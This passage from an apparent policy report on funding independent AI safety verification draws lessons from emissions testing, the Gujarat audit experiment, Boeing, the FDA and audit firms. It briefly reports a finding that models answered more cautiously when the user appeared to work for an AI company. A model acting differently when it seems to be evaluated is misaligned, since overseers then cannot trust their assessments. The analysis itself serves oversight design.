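| The developer | The developer | The next contract | Lenient verifiers win business |
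| Customers or investors | The buyers of the report | Subscribers | Each buyer waits for others to pay |
| An insurer | The insurer | The insurer's money | Claims for rare disasters come too late to teach much |
| Taxpayers | A government | Budget and political support | Too few staff to keep up |
| All developers, through a levy | Whoever runs the pool | Future assignments | Somebody must be able to judge accuracy |

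### When the developer hires and pays

Suppose an assessor expects $6 million of future work from a developer if it reports that a model is safe, and none if it reports a fault. A regulator re-checks one report in five. By the earlier formula for audit probability, the penalty for a false report has to reach $24 million before honesty is more profitable, and a small assessor would go bankrupt well before paying that much. If someone other than the developer assigns the work, a harsh report costs the assessor no future business, so a false report saves it only the expense of doing the tests properly. If that expense is $500,000, a penalty of $2 million is enough.

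Car emissions tests provide a lot of evidence on how payment affects a verifier's findings. In New York State, drivers choose a private garage to test their car, at a price the state fixes. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million tests at 11,423 garages and other facilities between 2007 and 2010. A garage earned $11 or about $27 from a test, but a loyal customer could bring in thousands of dollars of repairs. Drivers whose car failed were 11 percent less likely to come back the next year.

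Each additional competitor within 0.2 miles raised a garage's pass rate by just under 0.1 percentage points, from an average of 93 percent, or about one extra pass for every 80 failures. The data are observational, so busy areas might differ in other ways, but several comparisons point to competition as the cause. Facilities that tested only their own company's or agency's vehicles, and so had no customers to lose, were no more lenient when more garages were nearby. The effect appeared in older cars, where the rules made it easier to pass a faulty car by clearing its stored error codes, and was close to zero in cars from 2001 onwards. New garages, which needed customers badly because about three-quarters of them closed within two years, reacted to competitors much more strongly than established ones. Many AI assessors are also young organisations with few clients.

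Bond ratings show a similar pattern. Bond issuers usually pay the agencies that rate their bonds. Bennett and colleagues cite a 2011 study by Becker and Milbourn, which found that ratings rose after a third agency entered the market. Investors got less accurate information, even though nobody broke the law.

The New York effect is small, and *Competition and Misconduct in Certification Markets* (Barahona, Montero and Skorin, 2026) offers an explanation. In Chile, the government decides how many firms may inspect cars in each area, and about half of the areas in the study had only one. The study uses more than 15 million inspections of cars at least ten years old to measure the effect of a new firm's arrival. A car's chance of passing at the existing firms rose by nearly 10 percentage points. Their pass rates for emissions alone rose from 90 to about 95 percent, so they turned away about half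 as many polluting cars as before. Air pollution at nearby monitoring stations rose by about 20 percent.

The first competitor did most of the damage, and later ones added little. Most garages in New York already faced competition, so one more competitor made hardly any difference. When Barahona and colleagues applied the New York method to Santiago, which has many inspection firms, they also found almost no effect. A small effect from extra competition can therefore mean that leniency is already widespread.

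Chilean drivers pay for the inspection in every area, whether it has one firm or five, but they can choose the firm only where there is more than one. This suggests that a developer could pay for verification without corrupting it, as long as the developer couldn't pick the verifier. Barahona and colleagues recommend giving each area to a single firm, chosen by public tender, or assigning drivers to stations and charging those who want to switch. A monopoly would be riskier for AI than for car inspection, which follows a standard procedure. Assessors are still working out how to test frontier models, and a single assessor would miss the same problems at every developer.

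### The case for letting developers pay

Supporters of developer-paid verification have good arguments. The work needs people who understand the newest models, and those people mostly work for developers or closely with them. A developer can hire an assessor within days, while a government has to find a budget and recruit at public salaries. Taxpayers who never use the models don't have to fund the checks, and the funding grows with the need because a company that releases twice as many models pays for twice as many checks.

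In *Regulatory Markets*, Hadfield and Clark propose that developers pay private regulators licensed by the government. The government would set the safety outcomes, and the regulators would compete to find the best way of achieving them. Fathom, an organisation that campaigns for such laws, argues that technology moves too fast for fixed rules and that competing verifiers can keep improving their methods. A verifier that fails could lose its licence.

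Emissions tests suggest that audits and the threat of losing a licence may not be enough to keep verifiers strict. New York's licensing agency carried out nearly 7,000 open and undercover audits in 2010, revoked 66 licences and suspended 109. Chilean testing firms risked losing their concessions. Garages in both places still became more lenient when they had competitors, because they compete on what customers want, and a driver with a dirty car wants a pass. A developer racing its rivals wants a quick pass, though one that sells to banks or hospitals may also want a verifier those customers trust.

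In some markets, auditors can benefit from a reputation for accuracy. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, mention evidence that pollution auditors with a record of accuracy could charge more. They also suggest that a market with only a few large auditors gives each a stronger reason to protect its reputation, but they note that American experience with very concentrated markets has not been reassuring.

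A verifier can also please its client without writing anything false. It can agree to test for harms the developer has already fixed, or to leave internal use of the model out of the assessment. CDT's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that badly designed schemes could do more to protect AI companies than the public. It cites a 2021 New York City law requiring audits of AI hiring tools, which was apparently too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. Re-checking the results would not expose this problem, because they may be accurate even if the verifier tested for the wrong things.

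### The Gujarat experiment

The main part of the study by Duflo and colleagues is a rare test of what happens when a regulator changes the way auditors are paid. In the Indian state of Gujarat, heavily polluting factories had to submit a yearly audit by a private firm, which visited three times a year to measure pollution. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. Auditors needed certification, couldn't audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificate for false reports. But factories paid about $480 on average for an audit, while a proper one at a textile plant cost about $800, so some auditors were presumably not taking all the measurements.

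The researchers worked with the state's pollution regulator on 473 factories in two regions. They assigned about half at random to a new system with four parts:

- The researchers picked the auditor at random, and the factory had to use it.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of about $900, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 percent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
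- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the repeat readings. The most accurate half earned $1,050 per audit and the least accurate quarter $700.

The other factories kept the old system, but towards the end of the second year the engineers secretly repeated readings at a sample of them too. For one air pollutant, auditors had reported that 7 percent of these factories were over the legal limit, but the engineers found that 59 percent were. Most of the false readings fell just below the limit, where they were less likely to attract attention.

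Across all pollutants, 29 percent of readings under the old system falsely showed a factory within the limit, compared with about 5 percent under the new system. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more pollution at the factories where the pool paid them, so the improvement didn't simply come from better auditors moving to the new system.

Factories responded to the better reports by polluting less. Six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how much readings normally vary) lower at factories in the new system. Almost all of the improvement was in water pollution and at the dirtiest factories, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. The regulator's records suggest that honest reports changed behaviour only where they were likely to lead to a severe penalty. The regulator cut off power or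 threatened closure in more than 70 percent of actions against factories at over ten times the limit, but in less than 10 percent of actions against those just above it.

A few extremely dirty factories in the comparison group account for part of the result. When the researchers capped the most extreme 1 percent of readings, the reduction fell to 0.11. They estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per factory and produced benefits of about $7,300, but they call these figures tentative. The experiment lasted only two years, and over a longer period factories or auditors might have found ways to influence the engineers.

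The experiment introduced all four parts at once, so it can't show how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another. Without re-checks, an auditor can take a higher fee without doing better work, and re-checks do less good if a reputation for leniency still brings in work. The regulator was also unusually willing. It approved the changes and had staff on the study team, as 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* explains.

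The experiment tested what a levy could pay for, but not a levy itself, because the researchers raised the money for the pool. A levy would also help by changing the skip condition, since a developer that pays into the pool whether or not it uses a verifier saves nothing by skipping the check. In the earlier example without delay, a developer that bears a tenth of the loss refused a $150,000 check that was worth $72,000 to it. If it had already paid the levy, the check would cost it nothing extra and it would accept.

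The levy doesn't remove the cost of delay. If the check holds up a release for a week and rivals get ahead, the developer loses $1 million, which is still more than the $720,000 the check is worth to a developer that bears the whole loss. A pool therefore also needs a rule against releasing a model before the verifier finishes.

Repeating a check is also harder for AI than for pollution. Two engineers who sample the same pipe should get similar readings, but there is no agreed standard for a rigorous AI audit, and a model may respond differently to each assessor. Krywko reports that researchers at Transluce gave frontier models the same tasks while changing who the user appeared to be. The effects were small on average, but models tended to answer more cautiously when the user appeared to work for an AI company. Paying assessors for matching a second assessor's findings could therefore penalize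 an honest one. A pool could start with simpler re-checks, such as whether the assessor ran the tests it described and whether the recorded scores are right.

Random assignment would need changes too. An assessor needs time to learn how a developer's systems work, and a new assessor each year would have to start over. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where learning about a client is expensive. Random assignment would also require enough competent assessors to choose from.

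### When customers or taxpayers pay

Customers and investors want accurate findings more than the developer does, at least about risks to themselves. Some evidence from bond ratings supports having them pay the verifier instead. Duflo and colleagues describe a study by Strobl and Xia, who compared ratings of the same companies from two agencies, one paid by issuers and the other by investors. The gap between the ratings was wider when the issuer-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake.

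Raising the money is difficult. Suppose a $150,000 assessment would be worth $500 to each of 1,000 customers. Together they should be willing to pay for it, but none would buy it alone, and each would rather read a copy that someone else had bought. A verifier can charge for its report by showing it only to subscribers, but then the public can't see the findings.

Customers also buy the tests they need. Booz Allen, a large American contractor, evaluates AI systems for clients. Its head of AI said in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) that many existing evaluations measure only performance and leave out, for example, how often a model creates software vulnerabilities. A client has a reason to pay for that test, since the vulnerabilities would be in its own software. But outside buyers can't access an unreleased model unless the developer agrees.

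Taxpayers can fund checks for harms that affect everybody, and a government tester doesn't depend on the developer for its next contract. It does need staff, computing power and a government that wants the work done. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a proposal to require tests by CAISI, the American government's AI testing centre, before a frontier model is released. CAISI could not block the release, and if it missed a deadline the developer could go ahead. The requirement's strength would therefore depend on CAISI's capacity. If 15 models needed tests in a year and CAISI could finish only ten on time, five could be released without a complete check. Developers could make this worse by releasing several models at once, and a government that disliked the rule could weaken it by cutting CAISI's budget without changing the law.

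### How AI assessors get their money and their access

METR has said that it takes no funding from frontier developers, as Curi reports, although OpenAI gave it free computing credits for the July inquiry. A developer therefore can't threaten to stop paying METR, but it can withdraw METR's access to its models, and access may matter as much as money to an organisation that exists to study frontier models.

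Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that no conflict-of-interest policy like the one in AEF-1 can stop an assessor from worrying about whether the developer will invite it back. AEF-1 is a standard for independent assessments from the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of assessors. He also lists gaps that the standard could close. Its employment check overlooks recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, and donors to an assessor can have undisclosed stakes in AI companies. An assessor can therefore refuse a developer's money and still depend on people who gain when the developer does well.

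*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) is more favourable to AEF-1, crediting it with requiring assessors to disclose conflicts, including financial dependence. It accepts that auditors may be commercial companies, but says their pay shouldn't depend on the result. It also recommends waiting periods before staff move between auditors and developers, limits on selling other services to the same client, and public registers of conflicts. Strict rules would exclude many of the best-qualified people, since many experts on frontier AI own shares in the companies.

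Personal ties are common in such a small field. Curi reports that one of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who later joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR says he joined after the investigation ended. An Anthropic employee also left to work at METR. AI companies and safety officials reply that the field has always been close-knit and that former developer staff are well suited to the work. Neither tie shows that anyone changed a finding, but outsiders cannot easily rule it out.

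Placing assessors inside a company gives them better access but may make them less independent. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed doing this in September 2026. He said that assessors could publish their findings, and that Anthropic could redact proprietary, legally privileged or security-sensitive material but could not remove a finding just because it was unfavourable. Lilian Edwards, a technology law scholar, told Krywko that decisions about redaction would be commercial and political, and that working alongside the staff was likely to lead to "cultural capture". Maurice Chiodo, the Cambridge auditor, gave the example of Friday drinks, saying that it is hard to criticise people who have become almost your friends.

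Smaller assessors may not be able to refuse developers' money. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* calls the present funding brittle and warns that many assessors are small enough to become dependent on the companies they assess. Public money would reduce that dependence but wouldn't guarantee access. The White House's framework for frontier AI is voluntary, so government testers working under it also rely on developers' cooperation. Henry Papadatos, who runs the safety organisation SaferAI, told Curi that companies' current efforts are good but rest on goodwill alone.

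### Making insurers pay

In AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, the Institute for Law and AI, a think tank, proposes replacing developers' choice of verifier with compulsory insurance. Under most current proposals for licensed verifiers, developers would select and pay the organisations that certify them, so a strict verifier could lose clients. If developers had to carry liability insurance instead, the institute argues, insurers would risk their own capital on their assessments, because they would have to pay for the damage caused by a model they wrongly approved.

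This improves on a verifier that loses only its reputation, but the earlier example shows its limits. Suppose an insurer covers the whole $1 billion loss and prices the risk perfectly. It would charge $720,000 more if the developer skipped the middle layer. In a race, the layer costs the developer $1.15 million, including the delay, so the developer would skip it, pay the higher premium and save $430,000. Perfectly priced insurance gives the developer the same incentive as full liability, which also failed to make it keep the layer in a race.

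Real policies also have limits. An insurer that pays at most $100 million for an accident values the layer at $72,000, the same as a developer that bears a tenth of the loss. It would insist on a $150,000 check only if its limit were above about $208 million. Victims and taxpayers would bear any damage beyond the limit.

Competition could also make insurers lenient, much as it can lead garages to pass cars that should fail emissions tests. The middle layer prevents a bad release in 0.072 percent of cases, so an insurer that stopped requiring it for ten models a year would face an extra claim about once every 139 years. That insurer could undercut stricter ones for decades, and the managers responsible would probably have retired before anyone discovered the mistake.

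Insurers have sometimes priced rare disasters better than governments. *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026) gives the example of nuclear power in the 1970s. With very little data, insurers estimated one serious incident per 400 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year). The estimate in the latest government report at the time was one per 20,000. With 100 reactors running, the insurers' rate means an incident every four years, and the government's means one every 200 years. The insurers' figure turned out to be roughly right. Trout works for a company that insures AI risks, though he finished the underlying research before he joined it.

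Nuclear insurers also inspect plants, rate their safety, model accidents and accredit operators. Serious incidents have fallen by more than 90%, but insurers work alongside government regulators, so it is hard to tell how much of the decline they caused. Trout also cites American factories, where injury rates halved between 1926 and 1945 after the law made employers clearly liable and insurers sent in safety engineers. Factory injuries were common enough for an insurer to see quickly whether its advice worked.

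The record in cyber insurance is more mixed. For years insurers relied on questionnaires that clients filled in. Trout says that insurers now scan clients' systems continuously and require certain protections. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* argues that the market took about 20 years to mature and never built the means to verify clients' safeguards, so insurers could price risk but not control it. Both accounts can be true, because a scan can find an unpatched server without revealing how a company makes decisions. To avoid creating evidence of negligence, some insurers have supplied lawyers who stopped outside investigators from sharing their findings with the client, which reduces the insurer's loss without removing the danger.

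CSIS focuses mainly on the many businesses that use AI, whose systems insurers can't see. Frontier developers should be easier to inspect, because there are few enough that an insurer could send a team to each, but the insurer would need the same scarce experts as any other verifier. The Insurance Business article *AI must be blocked until independently audited, says Anthropic chief* quotes the view that compulsory independent audits would let insurers offer clearer cover. If insurers are waiting for somebody else to verify the models, insurance can't replace that verification.

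Insurers may also refuse to insure the worst cases. According to Trout, OpenAI and Anthropic already can't buy enough cover, even for harms far smaller than the disasters that experts warn about. If insurers refuse, compulsory insurance would either stop frontier development or force the government to step in. After the September 11, 2001 attacks, insurers lost $32.5 billion and withdrew much of their terrorism cover, and the American government had to support the market. CSIS proposes a federal backstop for AI, which would make cover available but give insurers less reason to inspect for losses that taxpayers would bear.

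Large companies could also avoid outside insurers by insuring themselves. Google and Microsoft already cover some of their own risks through captives, which are insurers they own. If a developer could meet the insurance requirement this way, it would again choose and pay its own verifier, while smaller competitors would have to buy expensive cover from outside insurers.

Trout prefers a mutual, a nonprofit insurer that the developers would own together. Each would pay a premium based on its risks, and no single developer would control the board. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) proposes a similar incentive through shared liability. If each developer had to help pay for its rivals' disasters, it would want to know what they were doing. Large American law firms already insure one another despite competing hard. A mutual could also require every member to wait for the same check, which would address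 the delay problem that ordinary insurance leaves. However, the members might agree on a standard that suits all of them. In the earlier two-developer example, firms that bore only a tenth of the loss preferred to skip the check together.

Investors could also take on some of the risk. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* describes catastrophe bonds, in which investors put up money in advance and receive regular payments from the developer. If a defined disaster happens, they lose the money. Because the money is already set aside, the bond can't fail to pay the way a bankrupt insurer can. But an investor with a small share of a bond has little reason to pay for an inspection, and would probably rely on whatever assessment the developer supplied.

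A government could provide the insurance itself. Trout (2024) proposes a compulsory programme in which developers of large models pay the government a fee that rises with the risk. The fee lets the government reward safer behaviour without relying on insurers to pass the incentive on. The government would still have to inspect each model to set the right fee, so the shortage of staff would still be a problem. Trout's financial argument for the programme rests on what governments would have to pay after a disaster. He accepts that this argument doesn't extend to existential risks, because no government could pay for those either.

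## Skipped inspections in aviation, medicines and auditing

Aircraft manufacturing, drug manufacturing and company auditing have had compulsory layers of checks for decades, and official records show how checks in each were missed. Boeing removed inspections that it thought it could replace with better tools. A government agency ran short of investigators for drug plants. Junior auditors ran out of time and signed for work they hadn't done.

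### Boeing's second set of eyes

An American aircraft maker must run a quality system that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has approved. On a Boeing assembly line, a quality inspector usually checks a mechanic's finished work and signs to accept it. Boeing audits its own factories, and FAA inspectors also audit its 737 factory in Renton, Washington, at least 18 times a year, usually with one or two weeks' notice. The FAA also delegates some of its own checks to Boeing employees, who approve certain work on the agency's behalf while Boeing pays their salaries.

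According to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Boeing's overhaul of quality controls hits inspector jobs* (2019), Boeing planned in early 2019 to eliminate thousands of quality checks done by a second person. The company told its machinists' union that it would also cut about 450 inspector positions that year and perhaps as many in 2020. The Seattle area had just over 3,000 Boeing inspectors, so the plan would have reduced their number by up to 30 percent.

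The Hill's *Despite 737 scrutiny, Boeing pushing ahead with plan to replace inspectors* quotes a statement in which Boeing described the inspections it was targeting as "second-layer inspections for stable processes". Boeing expected new tools and simpler tasks to prevent mistakes, so that staff could check one part in 100 or 1,000 instead of every part. It also argued that inspection didn't work very well. The Bulletin's *Boeing overhauls quality controls* cites company data showing that inspections were "at best 87 percent effective" at spotting defects.

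That figure supports keeping inspectors more strongly than Boeing suggested. If mechanics get 100 jobs wrong and inspectors catch 87, 13 defects remain. Without inspectors, the new tools would have to prevent 87 of the 100 mistakes to do as well. Sampling one part in 100 would catch about one of the 100 mistakes if they were isolated slips, though it could reveal a badly adjusted tool that was spoiling every part. Boeing's argument was therefore reasonable for jobs that mechanics do the same way on every aircraft, but weak for unusual ones.

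Inspections also delay production. A student team from the University of Michigan's Tauber Institute (2021) studied the 737 line and found that mechanics waited an average of 51 minutes for an inspector to respond, out of a 90-minute sign-off period. More than half of the delay was therefore waiting time, which more inspectors or better scheduling could shorten. Some of the delay that a check seems to cause may come from having too few people to do it.

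Gates reported in *Citing audit, Boeing quality inspectors question job cuts* that Boeing's inspectors objected to the planned job cuts and pointed to a recent quality audit that had missed one of its targets. The company replied that the monitoring had worked as intended by finding problems.

The FAA had been objecting to similar changes for years. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Preliminary Information from the Subcommittee’s Inquiry into Boeing’s Safety and Quality Practices* (2024) describes a formal request from 2016, after an FAA audit found that a new Boeing policy let production staff without the required authority accept certain tests. Boeing blamed unclear wording and promised to correct it. In November 2017 the FAA sent three more letters, and one of the policies it objected to dated from four months after that promise.

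A second Senate memo, *New Details of Boeing’s Safety Failures and Pressure to Prioritize Profits* (2024), cites an FAA official who recalled the agency telling Boeing "we don't care who inspects, we just want it inspected", but said the people who took over the inspections were less skilled than their predecessors. After another FAA letter in 2021, Boeing agreed to assess the risk and get a second approval before it gave an inspection to production staff. The FAA confirmed in 2023 that Boeing had fixed the problem, seven years after the 2016 request.

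Elizabeth Lund, Boeing's senior vice president for quality, later told accident investigators, "We are undoing much of what was done there", and said she didn't think the company had properly examined all the risks. Boeing said in 2024 that it had 20 percent more inspectors in its commercial aircraft business than in 2019. That figure doesn't show how many of the removed inspections Boeing restored.

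### The door plug

Some versions of the Boeing 737 have exit openings that airlines don't need if they install fewer seats. A panel called a door plug fills each unused opening, and four bolts stop it from sliding upwards out of its fittings. On 5 January 2024, the left plug of an Alaska Airlines 737-9 came off about six minutes after take-off from Portland, Oregon. Eight people had minor injuries, and the two seats nearest the hole happened to be empty. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American air accidents, concluded in *In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug, Alaska Airlines Flight 1282* (2025) that all four bolts were already missing when Boeing delivered the aircraft.

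The trouble started when Boeing's quality staff caught an incorrect repair record. In September 2023, a contract mechanic and a contract inspector for Boeing's supplier Spirit AeroSystems recorded that they had replaced five faulty rivets beside the plug. Boeing's staff found that somebody had only painted over them. (Spirit said the mechanic had confused two aircraft.) Boeing insisted on a proper repair, and someone had to take out the bolts and open the plug to reach the rivets.

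Boeing's rules required a removal record whenever anyone disturbed work that an inspector had already accepted. The record would have listed the parts to put back and required a final quality inspection, but nobody created one. Someone opened the plug on 18 September, and someone closed it the next evening, when none of the staff allowed to close it were on duty. Investigators never learned who opened or closed it. The only member of the door team with long experience of plugs was on leave. On 20 September an inspector signed off the area after confirming that all the steps for the rivet repair had signatures. She did not look at the aircraft, and interior panels already covered the plug.

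The evidence does not show that the 2019 inspection cuts caused this accident, although one FAA manager told investigators that they "could have been impactful" for safety or quality. The inspection that should have found the missing bolts was still compulsory in 2023. It didn't happen because nobody had recorded the plug's removal, so no inspector knew there was anything to inspect. In its statement of probable cause, the NTSB cited Boeing's failure to provide adequate training, guidance and oversight, and did not mention the earlier cuts.

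Boeing had defended fewer inspections for stable processes, but opening a plug was nothing like a stable process. The company's records show 62 openings on 28 aircraft since 2018, counting only those for which someone filled in the form. After the accident, airlines inspected nearly all of the 171 affected 737-9s and found the bolts in place on every aircraft they checked. Inspecting one aircraft in 100 would almost certainly have missed the one with no bolts.

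Boeing and the FAA both had warnings about the instructions for removal records, which ran to more than 50 pages and contained more exceptions than guidance on when a record was necessary. Boeing revised them 11 times between 2013 and 2023, largely by adding material, and the FAA accepted each set of corrections. The instructions came up in 16 compliance cases from 2018 to 2023. In the year before the plug was closed without its bolts, FAA inspectors audited Renton 76 times and recorded 68 alleged violations, but never cited those instructions. Only five inspectors covered the 737 programme. *FAA's Oversight Processes for Identifying and Resolving Boeing Production Issues* (2024), by the Transportation Department's inspector general, found similar weaknesses in the agency's auditing.

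Right after the accident, about 35 FAA staff began a six-week special audit of Boeing and Spirit, with roughly 48 hours' notice. They alleged 97 violations by Boeing and 21 by Spirit, more than in a year of routine audits at Renton. The extra staff probably explain much of the difference, but the short notice may have helped. Sam Mohawk, a Boeing quality investigator, alleges that before an announced FAA visit in June 2023, the company moved about 80 percent of some 60 improperly stored parts out of sight.

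The special audit also found people relying on other layers. A mechanic who couldn't take a required measurement marked the step as complete because it "gets checked at the final door check". Sagan warned about this kind of shirking among nuclear guards. Another mechanic had spent at least three years measuring gaps with a one-inch piece of ruler that he kept in his wallet. A quality inspector admitted having seen him do it, so a second check doesn't help if the person doing it has got used to the fault.

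The role of commercial pressure is less clear. Boeing's 737 output fell from about 52 a month in 2018 to fewer than ten, and the company then hired quickly to rebuild it, taking on many people who had never worked in manufacturing. One executive estimated that the share of employees with more than ten years' experience had fallen over a decade from nearly half to between 25 and 30 percent. Most of the production staff whom the NTSB interviewed did not think the pressure was excessive. The agency planned a larger survey but dropped it after a long strike, and it reached no conclusion. But in Boeing's own survey of about 2,100 manufacturing staff in May 2024, only 47 percent responded favourably to the statement that schedule pressure did not make their team lower its standards, according to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations.

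That survey took place while the FAA was limiting Boeing's 737 MAX production to 38 aircraft a month. Such a limit should weaken the reason to skip checks, because a factory already at the limit can't use the time saved to build more aircraft. The survey suggests that the pressure to skip them remained, perhaps because a factory below the limit still gains by going faster and managers still have daily targets.

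Boeing also added inspections at nine critical points in the build, and it no longer lets an aircraft move to the next position on the line with certain jobs unfinished unless a risk assessment permits it. The most promising fix is a redesigned plug, which Boeing expected to start installing on new aircraft in 2026. Its bolts will hang from cords when removed, and the interior panels won't fit unless new locking devices are engaged, so even a mechanic who has never heard of a removal record would notice the problem.

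### Too few investigators for the drug plants

A drug manufacturer has to test its own products and follow federal rules of good manufacturing practice. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) then inspects each plant for compliance. In this case the missing layer was the public one, the FDA's inspections. Companies didn't drop it to get ahead of rivals, and they had no power to restore it.

The COVID-19 pandemic almost stopped the FDA's foreign inspections. ECA Academy's *US Gov. Office asks FDA to improve Foreign Inspection Program* gives figures from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. The FDA was responsible for more than 4,000 foreign manufacturers in 2021. It carried out about 600 foreign inspections in 2019, but only three between March and October 2020 and 18 between then and April 2021. At the 2019 rate, it would have carried out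 around 650 in the 13 months from March 2020.

But the system was already stretched before the pandemic. Even at 600 inspections a year, the FDA would need nearly seven years to visit 4,000 plants once each. Foreign inspections peaked in fiscal year 2016, fell for two years and rose again in 2019, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Official Highlights Foreign Drug Manufacturing Oversight Challenges Faced by FDA*. The visits postponed during the pandemic added to a backlog of plants that the FDA had never inspected or had not inspected within five years.

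The earlier formula for audit probability shows how much this can weaken deterrence. Suppose a plant gains 10 by cutting corners and any inspection would catch it. If 15 percent of plants are inspected each year, roughly the 2019 rate, a penalty of 57 would be enough to deter it. At the pandemic rate of about half a percent, the penalty would have to be around 2,000. These rates are averages, and a plant with a bad record could expect a visit sooner. The GAO's inspection counts don't show whether any manufacturer took advantage of the drop in inspections.

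Inspections recovered only partly after travel resumed. According to *FDA Inspections*, a summary of a later GAO report, they were 36 percent below their fiscal year 2019 level, partly because the agency had less investigator capacity. The vacancy rate among drug investigators rose from 9 percent in November 2021 to 16 percent in June 2024. If the number of posts stayed the same, the agency had only about 8 percent fewer drug investigators, so vacancies alone can't explain the fall in inspections. High turnover reduces capacity by more than the vacancy rate indicates, because replacements need training before they can inspect a plant by themselves.

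Money was only part of the problem. The GAO's *FDA* (2026) reports that the agency's funding grew between fiscal years 2008 and 2024, mostly through fees that companies pay. These fees resemble the levy on developers discussed earlier, but they did not guarantee enough staff. An AI testing body funded the same way could collect the money and still fail to hire, especially if developers offered its best people higher pay.

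To fill the gap, the FDA used alternatives to visits, such as reviewing a plant's records remotely. These cost less and don't require travel, but as with the Boeing sign-off, the paperwork can be complete even if some of the work was never done. An investigator on site can look at things the manufacturer didn't choose to send.

This shortfall became public because Congress ordered the GAO to count the inspections in a spending law for 2023, not because anyone had died. GAO staff examined FDA data and interviewed the agency's officials and investigators. They recommended that the FDA find out why investigators leave and plan how to address the causes. As of January 2025, the FDA was also evaluating a trial of unannounced inspections, according to Pharma Manufacturing's *FDA’s inspections of foreign drug manufacturers remain challenged*. The vacancy figures end before the agency's 2025 reorganisation,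 which could have raised or lowered them.

### Auditors who sign for work they haven't done

An audit of a company's accounts also has several layers of checks. Junior staff work through a list of steps, such as confirming a bank balance or counting stock, and sign off on each one. More senior staff review the papers, and a partner signs the opinion that investors read. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress set up after the Enron scandal, later inspects a selection of the finished audits.

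The reviewers see a signature, which a junior can add without doing the step. Researchers call this premature sign-off. In a survey by Rhode (1978) for an American commission on auditors' responsibilities, more than half of the accountants who replied admitted having done it. *A Survey of Time Budget Pressure and Reduced Audit Quality Among Australian Auditors* (Coram, Ng and Woodliff, 2003) asked about a wider range of shortcuts, including accepting doubtful evidence, and found that 63 percent of respondents took one at least sometimes.

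These surveys are old, and they count a person who once skipped a trivial step the same as one who does it every week. They show that the practice was common among auditors, but not what share of audit work went undone.

The usual explanation is the time budget. An audit firm often agrees a fee in advance, so every extra hour reduces its profit, and a junior who goes over the budget looks slow. Experiments support this. In *The Effects of Time Pressure and Audit Program Structure on Audit Performance* (McDaniel, 1990), staff auditors did the same task under different time limits, and those with less time worked less effectively. Coram and colleagues followed their survey with an experiment in 2004, using hypothetical cases. Time pressure made auditors more willing to take shortcuts, and for one of the two shortcuts tested, the effect depended on how likely the accounts were to be wrong. This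 suggests that auditors skip some steps selectively, like the nurses who omit a second check when the risk seems low.

The skip condition used so far compares the developer's costs and benefits, so it doesn't cover premature sign-off, where an employee decides to skip the work and the firm may not know. The firm can want the layer and pay for most of it, but still not get it because it allowed 30 hours for 40 hours of work. An AI developer could cause the same problem by giving its reviewers a fixed release date and more transcripts than they can read, and its records would still show a completed review.

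The PCAOB looks for audits in which the firm did not gather enough evidence to support its opinion. Such a finding doesn't mean that the accounts were wrong or that anyone lied about a step, but it does mean that a check fell short. At the Big Four, the largest audit firms, the share of inspected audits with this kind of deficiency was 26 percent in both 2022 and 2023, 20 percent in 2024, and 8 percent in 2025. Thomson Reuters' *Big Four Firms Show Significant Improvement in PCAOB Audit Inspection Results* gives the 2025 results for six firms:

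| Firm | Inspected audits with a serious deficiency, 2025 |
|---|---|
| Deloitte | 5% |
| Ernst & Young | 5% |
| PricewaterhouseCoopers | 9% |
| KPMG | 13% |
| Grant Thornton | 33% |
| BDO | 34% |

The small differences in this table mean little. PricewaterhouseCoopers' figure comes from six deficient audits out of 64, according to Accounting Today's *PCAOB inspection reports of largest audit firms show improvements*. If those 64 were a random sample, the firm's true rate could easily be anywhere from 4 to 19 percent. They weren't random, because the PCAOB mostly chooses audits it considers risky.

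If the numbers are right, the Big Four's improvement is the best example in these industries of competitors keeping up a costly check. All four firms improved in the same period, and even KPMG's rate was lower than the lowest of the four rates a year earlier. The firms compete for many of the same clients, and one might win some of them by offering a cheaper, less thorough audit. But the same inspector reviews all four and publishes results under each firm's name, so a firm that does less thorough audits risks a bad report that its rivals can show to clients.

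There are reasons to doubt the improved inspection results. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026) notes that improvement usually slows as a rate approaches zero, but this improvement sped up. The regulator's chair was also forced out in July 2025, and by the time it released the results, the regulator had a mostly new board and inspection programme. Bloomberg Tax's *US Audit Enforcement Plunges Under Interim Watchdog Leader* (2026) reports that the regulator brought 37 disciplinary actions in 2025, down from 51, and that its penalties fell by half to about $17.6 million. The regulator's 2026 budget is 9 percent smaller.

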